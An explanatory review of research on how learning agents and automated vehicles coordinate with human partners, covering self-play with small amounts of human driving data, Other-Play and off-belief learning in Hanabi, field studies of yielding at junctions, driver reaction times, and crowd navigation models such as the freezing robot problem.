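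In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) repeated the idea with a much faster simulator, which let them train for 20 billion steps instead of 140 million. They also varied the amount of human data. In the table, a collision counts only if the agent caused it. The last row shows SMART, a leading imitation system.

| Training | Driving data | Caused a collision | Left the road |
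|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-play only** | None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| **Self-play with the penalty** | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| **Self-play with the penalty** | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| **Self-play with the penalty** | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| **Self-play with the penalty** | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| **Imitation (SMART)** | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Almost all the benefit came from the first half hour. That fits the explanation for the traffic game, since the data only have to steer self-play towards a human way of driving. The agents also took longer to finish a scene, averaging 64 steps compared with 38 for self-play alone, and they kept larger gaps and yielded more at junctions. Their crashes were milder, with 2% involving a change of speed above 15 mph, compared with 23% for self-play alone.

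The gain in safety partly reflected a change in how the agents failed. Agents with 30 minutes of data left the road more than twice as often as agents with none. When every collision and every departure from the road counts as a failure, both groups completed about 97% of scenes.

Self-play can also produce human-like driving with no human data if designers write human driving habits into the reward, but they have to think of every habit that matters. Cornelisse and colleagues give the example of GIGAFLOW, a system from 2025 that needed nine separately tuned reward terms as well as randomised training conditions. *SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a large reference model trained on the whole Waymo dataset, and rewards agents at every step for actions to which the model assigns a high probability. It mainly penalises agents for doing things people rarely do, whereas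 the other two studies mainly penalise them for neglecting things people often do.

All the collision figures above come from tests with recorded drivers, who can't react. If the agent pulls out, the recorded car carries on as it did in the recording, so the test can't show whether a real driver would have braked, or whether both would have stopped and waited. Good scores on such a test can mislead. Agents that Cornelisse and colleagues trained directly against the recordings had the lowest collision rate with recorded drivers, at 0.2–0.3% of scenes, but crashed in 0.8–1.2% of scenes with one another. In the 200 scenes with the most difficult interactions, agents with the human-data penalty caused collisions 2.1–2.8% of the time.

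Both studies by Cornelisse took their demonstrations from the automated vehicle that recorded each scene, because its movements were the most accurately measured. The "human" data the agents learned from may therefore include some driving by software. Half an hour of nine-second clips is also unlikely to contain many examples of a local custom such as the Pittsburgh left.

### Removing arbitrary choices

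Data help only if the designer knows which group the agent will join. Hengyuan Hu and colleagues proposed *Other-Play* in 2020 for cases where the partner could be anyone. Instead of finding out which arbitrary choice the partner has made, the agent learns to avoid making one. The method has four steps:

1. The designer lists the *symmetries* of the game, meaning the ways of relabelling it that change nothing important.
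2. Before each practice game, the computer draws one relabelling at random for each player separately.
3. The agent plays with a copy of itself, each seeing the game under its own labels.
4. The agent learns the policy with the highest average reward over all these games.

In the earlier game, two players get 10 for matching on either of two indistinguishable options, here called left and right, or 9 for matching on a third. In ordinary self-play, an agent and its copy might settle on left and earn 10 every time. A pair from another run might settle on right, and an agent from the first run would then earn nothing with an agent from the second. Other-Play swaps left and right at random for each player during training. An agent that always chooses "left" then matches its copy only half the time and averages 5. The third option is never swapped, so copies that choose it always earn 9. The agent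 therefore learns to choose the third option, as team reasoners do, and so will an agent from any other run.

Other-Play would remove a convention that a driving agent needs. Keeping left and keeping right are mirror images, so if a designer listed that symmetry, the agent would have no preferred side and would be useless in a country where drivers keep to one. Other-Play suits partners who have no shared history, but most human partners have some.

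The list of symmetries can also be incomplete. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, used a simulated kitchen in which only one of two cooks knows the recipe. An earlier study had swapped the ingredients at random, and its agents scored 47 in cross-play. When each agent's view was centred on the agent instead of on a fixed map, agents trained with the same method scored 117. With the fixed map, the agents had been forming conventions about positions in the room, which swapping ingredients did not prevent.

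Other-Play removes conventions based on arbitrary choices between symmetric options, but sometimes leaves agents with no other way to coordinate. Benintendi and colleagues show this with a game in which two agents have to pick the same card out of five, and neither position nor colour can distinguish one card from another. Agents trained by ordinary self-play always matched their own copies, but matched agents from other training runs only 20% of the time, the rate expected by chance. Other-Play agents matched all partners about 20% of the time, including their own copies.

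Two people with this problem would look at a card, see where the other was looking, and converge. Benintendi and colleagues built a version of this called MATE. Each agent's network weights some parts of an image more heavily than others, and these weights form a map of the agent's attention. At each step, an agent receives its partner's latest map, translated into its own labels. An extra term in training encourages the agent to attend to the objects its partner is about to attend to. After seven rounds of pointing at cards, each agent makes a final choice that the other can't see.

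MATE agents matched 87% of the time with copies of themselves and 82% of the time with strangers (agents from other training runs). Every part of the method was necessary. Without Other-Play, agents went back to private conventions, and without either the shared map or the extra training term, they matched strangers no more often than chance. The improvement was smaller in the kitchen, where the two cooks often couldn't see the same area. MATE scored 132 with strangers there, compared with 117 for Other-Play and 104 for ordinary self-play.

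Every partner in these tests was another agent that had learned by the same method and shared its attention map directly. People can't share such a map, and although a camera could estimate where a driver is looking, the estimate would be much rougher. Benintendi and colleagues leave open whether their method would work with people.

### Reading actions literally

Agents can also learn private conventions about what signals mean. Much of the research on this uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They use a limited supply of hints to tell each other which cards have a certain colour or number. The team plays cards in ascending order within each colour, loses a life for playing a wrong one, and can score at most 25.

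In the card game Hanabi, a hint that a card is red gives only its colour. Players can agree that it also means "play this card now", and agents in self-play often invent such agreements. Using one with a partner who doesn't know it leads to lost lives.

Hu and colleagues introduced *off-belief learning* in 2021 to control how much an agent infers from such a hint. A level-1 agent interprets past moves as if players had chosen them at random, but plans its future moves assuming that both players will follow the policy it is learning. A random player would hint at a red card whether or not it was playable, so a level-1 agent learns only the card's colour from the hint. A level-2 agent interprets past moves as those of level-1 players, a level-3 agent as those of level-2 players, and so on.

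Suppose 40% of red cards are playable at some point in the game. A level-1 agent that receives a red hint still puts the chance that the card is playable at 40%. But level-1 agents have some use for the literal information in a hint, and may give more hints about playable cards. If they are three times as likely to hint at a red card when it is playable, a level-2 agent should raise the chance to 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.6), or about 67%. It may then play the card, which gives level-3 agents more reason to use red hints for playable cards. Conventions still develop, but each one grows from the literal meaning of an action, so separate training runs are more likely to arrive at the same ones.

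### Training against varied partners

A third approach lets conventions form and prepares the agent for many of them. In its simplest version, researchers run self-play several times, keep the resulting agents and some half-trained versions of them, and train one new agent to work with all of these. The half-trained versions stand in for less skilled partners.

The collection is only useful if its members behave differently. In the game with four destinations, this simple version raised the score with strangers from 77 to only 236. Kang and colleagues produced more varied partners by penalising them for entering certain states, such as a particular square. A partner that has to avoid the usual route finds another way to do the job. The main agent practises half the time with copies of itself and half the time with these restricted partners, without knowing which states they are avoiding.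 It scored 957 with strangers, close to the 982 it scored with copies. Both kinds of practice mattered. In one kitchen layout, the agent scored 168 with strangers, but only 69 when it never practised with copies and 38 when it never practised with restricted partners.

That kitchen comes from Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a small space. Micah Carroll and colleagues made it a standard test in 2019. They were among the first to show that agents from self-play play badly with new partners, and they trained networks on recorded human games to serve as stand-ins for people. Kang and colleagues used such stand-ins and also had 40 people play one-minute games with agents from each method, without telling them which method had produced each agent. Kang's agent scored highest in all five kitchens and collided with people least often, and players rated its teamwork the smoothest.

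An agent that can handle many conventions still has to work out which one its partner is using. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) first sorts recorded play by simulated agents into types of strategy. During a game, the agent uses each type to predict its partner's next action and gives more weight to the types that predict well. It then plays its best response to the type with the most weight.

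This is like working out which town's drivers one is watching, except that a human partner may change strategy partway through. Suppose one type would take each observed action with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. After ten actions, the odds favour the first type by about a million to one. If the partner then switched, the agent would need to see ten contrary actions to return to even odds. Li and colleagues therefore take a small part of the total weight after every action and share it equally among the types. With 5% shared out in this example, three contrary actions put the other type ahead.

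In a study with 119 people, teams with this agent scored higher than teams with either of two comparison agents. Participants also rated it more fluent and more trustworthy than an ordinary agent trained on a varied collection of partners. But in tests with simulated partners, it did worse than that ordinary agent in a kitchen where each cook depended completely on the other. Li and colleagues think it had trained with too many unhelpful partners to learn that task properly.

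These are the most direct tests of agents with people in this line of research, and the results are encouraging. However, Overcooked is a forgiving game, because a collision delays the two players only briefly and they have minutes to get used to each other, whereas two drivers at a junction get one attempt.

### Partners who can change their convention

An agent that always adapts to its partner may miss a better convention that the partner would have been willing to adopt. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, train agents to look for one, using partners at three levels:

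1. Level-0 agents come from self-play and each follow one fixed convention. The researchers sort them into groups according to how well they score with one another.
2. Level-1 agents learn to adapt to level-0 agents from several of these groups, but never from all of them.
3. The level-2 agent trains with partners from both lower levels, without being told what any of them can do.

The level-2 agent learns to probe. It tries a more valuable convention, watches whether the partner follows, and adopts the partner's convention if not. For example, in a 20-round game, the partner's current convention might score 4 points a round and a better one 10. Following the partner from the start would score 80. Probing for four rounds that score nothing would lead to a total of 160 if the partner then switches and 64 if not, so probing is worthwhile when the chance of a switch is above one in six.

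When some conventions yielded higher rewards than others, ConventionPlay agents did 10–50% better than rival methods with adaptable partners and up to 5% worse with fixed ones. In a repeated matching game with a partner fixed on the worst convention, they probed for three to six rounds before adopting it, while most other agents adopted it within three. The largest gains came in a simulated factory, where rival agents often got stuck because each waited for the other to commit to a plan.

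All the partners were simulated, and a failed probe lost them only a few points. At a junction, driving forward to see whether the other car gives way could cause a crash. An automated vehicle might probe more safely, for instance by edging forward, but it would then need to predict how the other driver would respond.

### Comparing human and machine conventions in Hanabi

A low cross-play score shows that two agents have different conventions, but not what those conventions are. Conventions are harder to study in people, because researchers can't retrain them to see what changes. In 2021, Ho Chit Siu and colleagues studied people in Hanabi teams with learned and rule-based agents. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*, instead looked for conventions directly in records of play, using a measure called the *convention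 gap*.

Each time a player plays a card, a program calculates the exact chance that the card is wrong, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. Then

convention gap = average predicted failure rate − actual failure rate.

If the literal information implies that 40% of a set of plays should fail and only 5% do, the gap of 35 percentage points means the players must have known something more. They could have been following a convention, but a partner who tends to hint at playable cards would also produce a gap.

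Across the five levels of off-belief learning, the gap rose steadily from +1.57 points at level 1 to +21.68 at level 5. For people it was +26.16, based on 425 games between 155 players on a public website. The people scored lower in the game, however, averaging 18.52 out of 25, while level-5 agents averaged 24.16 when playing with copies of themselves.

The people on this website belong to a community that publishes a system of conventions and teaches it to newcomers. Their gap therefore comes from players who have studied the same conventions, and it would probably be smaller among casual players. A second set of 1,858 games from the same community, chosen for high scores, had a very similar gap of +27.62.

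The overall figures hide how uneven the difference is.

| When the player played the card | Gap for level-5 agents | Gap for people |
|---|---|---|
| **Just after a colour hint about it** | +40.3 | +40.9 |
| **Just after a number hint about it** | +11.9 | +20.1 |
| **Just after a colour hint about a different card** | +13.7 | +61.3 |

The first row accounts for three-quarters of the level-5 gap. Over the levels of training, the agents gradually learned the rule that a colour hint means "play this card", and people use the same rule about as well as the agents do.

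People and agents differ in the last row. In a move that the community calls a finesse, a player hints about one card to get their partner to play another card from an agreed position. The records contain 193 cases in which a person played a card that had received no hints, just after a colour hint about a different card. Judging by the literal content of the hints alone, 69.6% of these plays should have failed, but only 5.7% did. Agents at every level hardly ever made such plays. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that off-belief learning may be unable to produce them, because it starts from players whose hints about one card carry no message about another.

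The researchers did not pair the agents with people, but this difference in conventions would probably cause a mismatch. A person who hints at one card to get another played would be relying on an inference that the agent doesn't make, and the agent might play the hinted card instead. The agent's score of 24.16 with copies of itself does not reflect this problem.

Fukushima and Puphal also tested how much the agents depended on particular conventions by preventing them from playing cards in the eight situations that contributed most to the level-5 gap. When they blocked one situation at a time, the eight losses added up to 0.77 points. The agents lost 1.84 points when all eight were blocked together.

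When Fukushima and Puphal stopped the agents from playing a card immediately after a colour hint, they made many of the same plays a turn later, and those plays succeeded just as often. Blocking several conventions at once left the agents fewer substitutes. The agents had no chance to retrain, so the losses might shrink with practice. A developer who removes one convention from an agent and sees little change in its score still can't conclude that the convention had no effect, because the agent may have used another in its place.

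## Field studies of how road users settle who goes first

Road users leave no record like that of a Hanabi game, where a program can compare every play with every hint, so researchers count what road users do at junctions, film encounters, or ask drivers what they would do. They find that drivers often follow a rule other than the legal one, often regularly enough for an observer to predict what they will do.

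### Formal and informal rules

Traffic researchers distinguish formal rules, set by law and road signs, from informal ones. An informal rule develops when many drivers in a given situation behave in a way that the law doesn't require and may forbid, as with the Pittsburgh left.

In 2005, the psychologists Gunilla Björklund and Lars Åberg published a survey of 1,276 Swedish drivers, who said how often they would yield to another car at ten imagined crossings. None of the crossings had a main road, so the law required drivers at all of them to yield to traffic from the right. The drivers' answers depended partly on the other car's direction, but they also tended to say they would yield less often to a car from a narrower road, and more often to a car that held its speed than to one that slowed down.

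Drivers also differed. One group reported rarely yielding and another always yielding. A third mostly followed the right-hand rule, while a fourth varied from crossing to crossing. A yield rate of 70% could therefore mean that every driver yields 70% of the time, or that 70% of drivers always yield and the rest never do. In the second case, an agent that knows only the average is at a disadvantage, as it was with the two towns in the first section.

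Björklund's doctoral thesis, *Driver Interaction* (2005), added a small field study, partly to check whether drivers' reports were accurate. *Two years on, half of drivers still unsure if Highway Code changes*, from the British motoring company RAC, gives good reason to check. In it, 71% of drivers said they gave way to pedestrians at junctions always or most of the time, but when the same people answered as pedestrians, 65% said drivers rarely or never stopped for them.

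### Two Belgian crossroads

De Ceunynck, Polders and colleagues (2012), in *Road Safety Differences Between Priority-Controlled Intersections and Right-Hand Priority Intersections*, observed drivers at two plain crossroads in the Belgian province of Limburg for 30 hours each. One had yield signs on the minor road, and the other had no signs, so drivers had to yield to any car from the right. All the approaches had the same width and speed limit, but at both crossroads one road carried about nine times as much traffic as the other.

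Drivers broke the priority rule in 15 of 182 encounters at the signed crossroads (8%) and in 54 of 201 at the unsigned one (27%). The published totals also show who broke it at the unsigned crossroads.

| Driver with legal priority | Encounters | Other driver went first |
|---|---|---|
| **On the busier road** | 86 | 8 (9%) |
| **On the quieter road** | 115 | 46 (40%) |

Many drivers treated the busier road as a main road, although legally it wasn't one. Suppose an agent with the junction payoffs from the first section arrives from the right on the quieter road. The law gives it priority, but drivers on the busier road yield only 60% of the time, and going is worthwhile only if they yield at least 87% of the time. If the agent were on the busier road, with the other car on its left, the other driver would yield 91% of the time, so the agent should go.

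De Ceunynck and colleagues also estimated how the drivers' approach affected the odds of a violation. The table covers the unsigned crossroads.

| Behaviour on approach | Odds of a violation multiplied by |
|---|---|
| **Driver without priority arrives first** | 3.3 |
| **Driver without priority holds speed instead of slowing** | 4.7 |
| **Driver without priority stops instead of slowing** | 0.16 |
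| **Driver with priority stops instead of slowing** | 8.6 |

If the chance of a violation were 20%, for example, the odds would be 1 to 4. Multiplying them by 4.7 gives odds of 4.7 to 4, or a chance of about 54%. Approach speed is therefore very useful for predicting violations.

Roadside observation is a more reliable guide to what drivers do than to why they do it. A driver with priority may stop to let the other car through, or because the other car is already pulling out, and an observer records the same stop in both cases. A driver who breaks the priority rule may not know the rule, may have misjudged the other car's speed, or may be in a hurry. To find out what effect stopping has, researchers would have to make one driver stop and keep everything else the same, as they can in a simulator. The comparison between signed and unsigned priority also covers only two crossroads, in dry weather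 and daylight.

### Signals made by moving

Drivers at the Belgian crossroads rarely used explicit signals, apart from their indicators. Across 383 encounters, observers recorded ten uses of the horn, headlights or a hand gesture. Nine of these were at the unsigned crossroads, and eight of those nine came from the driver with priority, possibly because drivers mostly gesture to give priority away.

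Driving schools are a good place to study how road users communicate, since instructors have to explain things that experienced drivers do by habit. In the 1990s, Oskar Juhlin observed students at a driving school in Sweden. According to *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Chang and colleagues, 2025), Juhlin interviewed participants, recorded driving sessions, and grouped by theme the incidents in which road users cooperated. Juhlin concluded that an automated vehicle without the social skills for this cooperation could seriously strain other road users, because they would have to cope with the misunderstandings.

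Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin (2016), in *Developing Socially Acceptable Autonomous Vehicles*, describe similar fieldwork for the carmaker Nissan. Their team filmed city junctions, interviewed people there, and travelled with drivers and pedestrians, who later watched the recordings and commented on them. One sequence of photographs shows two women and a waiting car at a junction:

1. The women walk up to the kerb without slowing, as people do when they are about to cross. The car waits.
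2. They step into the road. The woman on the left then slows down and looks left.
3. She points, and her companion looks where she is pointing. Both halt at the edge of the road.
4. The driver goes.

At first, the women's steady pace gives the driver reason to expect them to cross. When they slow down, this becomes less certain, though they could just be checking for traffic. When they point, the driver can see that they are together and still deciding where to go, so they are not about to cross. A program that tracked them as two separate moving objects would have much less information, and might keep waiting when a human driver would have left.

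In traffic videos from India, Spain, France, Chile and the United States, road users communicate through gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping. Drivers can offer to let another driver go first by slowing down well before a junction, or refuse by holding their speed. Creeping forward from a standstill is more like asking to go first, since the driver can still stop if the other car doesn't slow down.

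Sometimes both sides offer to let the other go first. In another of Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin's sequences, a woman at a four-way stop holds her partner back and waves a driver on. The driver waves back for them to cross, and they do. This is the standoff described in the first section, and it took a second round of gestures to end it.

Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin also describe a practice they call *piggybacking*. At an American four-way stop, cars are supposed to go in the order in which they arrive. Suppose a red car is crossing and blocking a blue car, which is next in line. A yellow car that arrived after the blue one has a clear path, so it crosses alongside the red car. This breaks the rule but doesn't delay the blue car, and people accept it. Pedestrians also piggyback on other pedestrians, and cars piggyback on slow bicycles.

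Nissan's engineers were keen to program this practice because their software already tracked the queue and which paths were clear. They had much more trouble with cases like the two women. They wanted diagrams of how a pedestrian changes from "waiting" to "crossing", but Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin found these very hard to draw because the same posture can mean different things depending on who else is there. Their photographs are good evidence that such details matter, but can't show how often, because the researchers chose them as examples.

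### A new rule and an old habit

Under a rule added to the UK Highway Code in 2022, drivers should give way to pedestrians who are crossing, or waiting to cross, a road the driver is turning into or out of. *Driver compliance with the 2022 UK highway code rule on giving way* (O'Toole, Christie and Poulter, 2025) reports on 809 observed encounters in London between pedestrians and drivers turning into a side road. Only 31% of the drivers gave way. Drivers gave way more often to a group than to one person.

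Sweden changed sides of the road in a single morning, while the British rule, a much smaller change, has gone badly. One difference is publicity, which O'Toole and colleagues describe as limited for the British rule. Another is the consequence of ignoring the change. A Swede who kept left on that Sunday would have met oncoming traffic, but a British driver who turns without stopping usually loses nothing, because the pedestrian expects this and waits. The old habit is still an equilibrium, because drivers have little reason to stop as long as pedestrians wait, and pedestrians have a strong reason to wait as long as drivers don't stop.

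Painted stripes may do more than the new rule did to make drivers give way. In *Yield decisions and perceived right-of-way at junctions*, Poulter, O'Toole and Christie (2026) showed 584 British drivers photographs of junctions for a second and a half each. Drivers were more likely to say they would give way if they knew the new rule, or if they saw zebra stripes across the side road, although simple stripes of this kind don't legally oblige anyone to stop. CIHT, Britain's professional body for highway engineers, reports in *Westminster trial shows side road zebra crossings can transform pedestrian priority* (2026) that such stripes also significantly improved compliance on real streets.

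Both parties can see the stripes when they meet, so the stripes come closer to common knowledge than a sentence in a rule book does. However, drivers might come to treat unmarked side roads as places where they needn't stop. Poulter and colleagues want more research to rule this out.

### Differences between places

For *Yielding behaviour and interaction at bicycle crossings*, Jonsson, Hydén and Svensson observed 25 cycle crossings in Swedish cities for six hours each. Where signs and road markings required drivers to yield, they did so in about 70% of encounters, compared with 73% at the unsigned Belgian crossroads and 31% at London side roads. These figures are not a sound basis for ranking the three countries, because the Swedish figure concerns cyclists, the Belgian one cars, and the London one pedestrians who may still be standing on the pavement.

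Comparable figures are scarce. In *Toward developing socially compliant automated vehicles*, Dong, van Arem and Farah (2025) reviewed research on automated vehicles that fit in with other traffic and found little on how driving norms and unspoken signals vary between cultures. The videos from five countries are the broadest recent comparison cited here, but they show which signals people use, not how often drivers yield.

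Yang and colleagues report that whether drivers give more weight to right of way or to order of arrival may vary from place to place. Suppose two cars approach a junction where traffic from the right has right of way, and the car on the left arrives half a second earlier. That car goes first if both drivers follow order of arrival, and waits if both follow right of way. But if the driver on the left follows order of arrival and the other follows right of way, both cars go.

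When the car on the right arrives first, the priority-to-the-right and first-come, first-served rules both let it go first, so these encounters can't show which rule people follow. Sugden raised this problem about learning from past play. At the Belgian crossroads, violations were more likely when the driver without priority arrived first, which suggests that both rules can operate at the same place.

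*An invariant may drive the decision to encroach at unsignalized intersections* measured how much distance drivers left when they turned across the path of an approaching car. The distance was almost the same in different scenarios at one intersection, although the researchers had expected it to vary widely. It did differ between intersections. Drivers may have an unspoken sense of how much room is normal at a particular spot. If so, an agent that has learned how people drive in a city could still misjudge what they will do at a particular intersection.

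### Social accidents

Roni Factor, David Mahalel and Gad Yair argued in 2007 that some crashes are "social accidents". In their model, social groups have their own ways of seeing and doing things, so drivers from different groups can read the same situation differently and make conflicting decisions, even if neither is reckless. Their theory attributes these crashes to mismatched conventions between social groups rather than between towns.

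The evidence for it is mixed. *Inter group differences in road traffic crash involvement* found large differences between groups in Israel, with a lower risk of severe crashes among people with more education and higher socioeconomic status. But a group can have more crashes for reasons unrelated to how its members read other drivers. In focus groups, Arab adults in Israel described different driving norms in Arab and Jewish towns, but they also pointed to worse roads and weaker traffic enforcement in Arab towns.

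Looking at who collides with whom is a better test. *Acciphilia on the road* (2011) combined Israeli collision records from 1983 to 2004 with census data and found that drivers were more likely to collide with someone from the same broad educational group. If social accidents were common, we might expect the opposite, with severe collisions involving drivers from different groups unusually often.

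This is weaker evidence against a simple version of the theory than it seems, because collision records don't count the encounters that ended safely. Suppose 80% of encounters are between drivers from the same group, and encounters between groups are twice as dangerous. Two-thirds of collisions would still be between drivers from the same group. The study found that its result did not depend on geography, but people with similar jobs may still meet more often because they drive at similar hours and on similar kinds of road. Settling the question would require data on how often the groups meet.

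### Response times and surprise

When two road users misread each other, the outcome depends on how soon one of them reacts. In *How Long Does It Take to Stop?* (2000), Marc Green reviewed measurements of how long drivers take to get a foot to the brake. A driver who knows when and where a signal will appear takes about 0.7 to 0.75 seconds. This rises to about 1.25 seconds for an unexpected but common signal, such as the brake lights of the car in front, and to about 1.5 seconds when something suddenly enters the driver's path.

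The Highway Code allows nine metres of "thinking distance" at 30 mph. That equals 0.67 seconds, which suits a driver who already expects to brake. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels about 20 metres at that speed before touching the brake pedal.

These averages don't transfer easily to real traffic. Laboratory studies can time a response from a clear signal, such as a light coming on, but on a road the car in front may slow gently for several seconds, and it's hard to say when the driver behind should have responded. In *Modeling road user response timing in naturalistic traffic conflicts* (2024), Johan Engström and colleagues at Waymo propose measuring from the moment the evidence first violates the driver's expectations. In their model, the driver then revises their belief as more evidence arrives, and responds once the surprise is large enough. Drivers therefore take longer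 to respond to a car that drifts than to one that swerves suddenly, because the evidence arrives more slowly.

A simplified calculation shows why expectations matter so much. A driver on a main road sees a car approaching from a side road, where it should stop. Suppose that each tenth of a second without slowing is twice as likely if the car is going to pull out as if it is going to stop, and that the driver brakes once the car seems more likely to pull out than to stop.

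| Share of cars that normally stop | Evidence needed before braking |
|---|---|
| **60%** | 0.1 seconds |
| **90%** | 0.4 seconds |
| **99%** | 0.7 seconds |
| **99.9%** | 1.0 second |

If 90% of cars stop, the odds of a car pulling out start at 1 to 9 and must double four times to pass even. If 99.9% stop, they must double ten times. A nervous driver would brake at a lower probability and so respond sooner, but would still respond later when the convention is more reliable. People respond later when somebody breaks a more reliable convention, but they have to respond less often.

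Engström and colleagues fitted a simple version of their model to recordings of real crashes and near-crashes from a large American study of ordinary drivers. These recordings are much closer to everyday driving than a laboratory test is. However, someone who already knows that a conflict is coming has to infer from each video what the driver expected and when the evidence began to contradict it.

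The same explanation applies when the surprising manoeuvre is legal. Under the Highway Code, a car turning into a London side road should stop for a pedestrian waiting to cross. But if most drivers don't stop there, the driver behind has learned to expect the car to keep turning, and will probably brake later than if it had stopped at a red light. An automated vehicle that follows the rule can reduce the danger by slowing earlier, which gives the driver behind more time to realise that it is stopping.

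At the unsigned Belgian crossroads, just over half of the drivers on the busier road did not turn their heads to either side as they approached, although they were supposed to yield to cars from the right. Some may have noticed another car without turning. The rest would have had no warning until a car with the right of way was almost in front of them.

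## Models that predict how others will react to the agent's own move

Most road users watch the others around them and adjust to what they do, for example by making room for another car. The junction calculation in the first section left this out, and so do many programs that steer robots and cars among people. In a dense enough crowd, this omission can bring a robot to a standstill.

### The freezing robot

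The traditional way to steer a robot among people has three steps:

1. Track everyone nearby and forecast each person's path separately.
2. Choose the cheapest path for the robot that stays clear of all the forecasts.
3. Carry out the first moment of that path, then start again.

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) described how this fails and named the failure the "freezing robot" problem. Once the surroundings are complex enough, the planner finds every way forward unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours.

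*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) showed that a robot can fail to find a path through a crowd even if it forecasts each person's movements perfectly. If the forecasts treat everyone's path as fixed, the robot has to fit into whatever space is left, and each extra person leaves less. Many researchers had tried to solve the problem by forecasting individuals more precisely, because the further ahead a robot forecasts, the larger the area in which each person might be, until these areas cover the whole floor.

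Suppose four people are walking abreast down a corridor 3 metres wide. Each is half a metre wide, with gaps of 20 centimetres between them and at the walls. A robot 60 centimetres wide is coming the other way. If it forecasts their paths on the assumption that they won't react to it, it will find no way through, however accurate the forecast is otherwise. But if each person moved 20 centimetres towards the nearer wall, the middle gap would grow to 60 centimetres. People routinely make room for each other this way, and the robot's forecast doesn't account for it.

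Trautman and Krause's remedy was to forecast everyone's path together, with the robot as one of the crowd. The planner starts with separate forecasts and considers combinations of paths, one for each person and one for the robot. It then multiplies the probability of each combination by a factor for every pair at every moment,

1 − α exp(−*d*² / 2*h*²),

where *d* is the distance between the two, *h* sets the safety margin and α sets how strongly closeness counts. With α at 0.99, the factor is 0.01 for two paths that meet, 0.40 for paths a distance *h* apart, and 0.99 at three times that distance. The most probable combinations are therefore those in which everyone gives way a little. The robot takes the next step of its own path in the best combination, then recalculates. If somebody turns out not to be giving way, the new observations gradually outweigh the assumption that they will, and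 the robot goes round them.

### Lunchtime in a university cafeteria

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013) tested this in a cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology. Over about three months, they completed 488 runs in which a robot had to cross six metres of floor among 5 to 30 people getting lunch. If the robot came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision, an operator stopped it and the researchers counted the run as unsafe.

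| Planner | Runs | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate forecasts, several possible destinations per person** | 126 | 63% |
| **Joint forecast, one destination per person** | 89 | 28% |
| **Joint forecast, several possible destinations per person** | 108 | 19% |

The planner in the second row did much better than the planner in the first, even though it had a cruder model of where each person was heading. Allowing for people to make room mattered more than forecasting individuals well. The planner with separate forecasts tended to send the robot slowly along the walls, and the robot didn't steer precisely enough to avoid hitting them.

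The comparison between the first and last rows overstates the joint planner's advantage, because that planner happened to run in sparser crowds. Trautman and colleagues also report results by crowd density, so we can correct for this. If the joint planner had faced the same mix of densities as its rival and kept its own failure rate at each, about 32% of its runs would have been unsafe, which is still half the rival's rate. Above 0.8 people per square metre, both planners failed consistently.

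A simpler planner drove straight ahead, slowed whenever a collision looked possible, and was always safe. But it completed no runs at average densities above 0.55 people per square metre, because it waited for the crowd to thin out.

People can make room only for a robot they notice. The robot originally had a camera and a laptop on top and was nearly invisible to people in moderately dense crowds, so the researchers gave it the bulk of a human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat. An operator also stayed within a few metres during every run, which probably affected how people moved. The results therefore show that students at lunch give some cooperation to a conspicuous, supervised robot, but not that drivers would do the same for a car.

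Some remedies for freezing rely less on cooperation. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) had a robot work out where it was likely to freeze and steer round those areas, which cut freezing by more than 80% in difficult scenarios. This helps only if there is a way round, and a lorry in a lane that is about to end doesn't have one.

### Forecasting the reaction

*Conditional prediction* estimates what others will do if the agent follows a particular plan. The planner forecasts their behaviour separately for each of several plans and picks the plan with the best expected result. It then carries out the first step of that plan and repeats the process.

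Suppose an automated lorry is climbing a hill at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph), the fastest it can manage, and its lane is ending. A car is approaching from behind in the next lane at 25 metres per second, and the lorry would pull out 20 metres ahead of it. In a fixed forecast, the car holds its speed. In a conditional forecast, the driver starts to brake after 1.5 seconds, the typical response time when something suddenly enters a driver's path, and slows gently, by 2 metres per second every second.

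| Seconds after pulling out | Gap, fixed forecast | Gap, conditional forecast |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 20 m | 20 m |
| **1** | 15 m | 15 m |
| **2** | 10 m | 10.25 m |
| **3** | 5 m | 7.25 m |
| **4** | 0 m (crash) | 6.25 m |

In the conditional forecast, both vehicles are travelling at 20 metres per second after four seconds, and the gap stops shrinking. With the fixed forecast, a planner that looks ten seconds ahead needs a gap of more than 50 metres. If the cars in the next lane are 40 metres apart, the lorry will wait at the end of its lane until the traffic thins, which is an example of the freezing robot problem.

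The conditional forecast is only as accurate as its assumption about the driver. Researchers have tried several ways of predicting what the driver will do.

### Drivers who choose their best response

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, modelled the driver as someone who sees what the automated car is doing and makes the best response to it. To predict this response, the planner needs a model of what the driver wants. Sadigh and colleagues assumed that a driver's reward is a weighted sum of a few features, such as speed, position in the lane and distance from other cars. They recorded a person driving in a simulator and found the weights that made the recorded driving most probable, a method called *inverse reinforcement learning*. They assumed that the probability of an action is proportional to exp(*R*), where *R*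 is its reward to the driver, so poor actions are possible but rare.

The car then chooses its own plan *u* to maximise

*R*(car)[*u*, best response to *u*].

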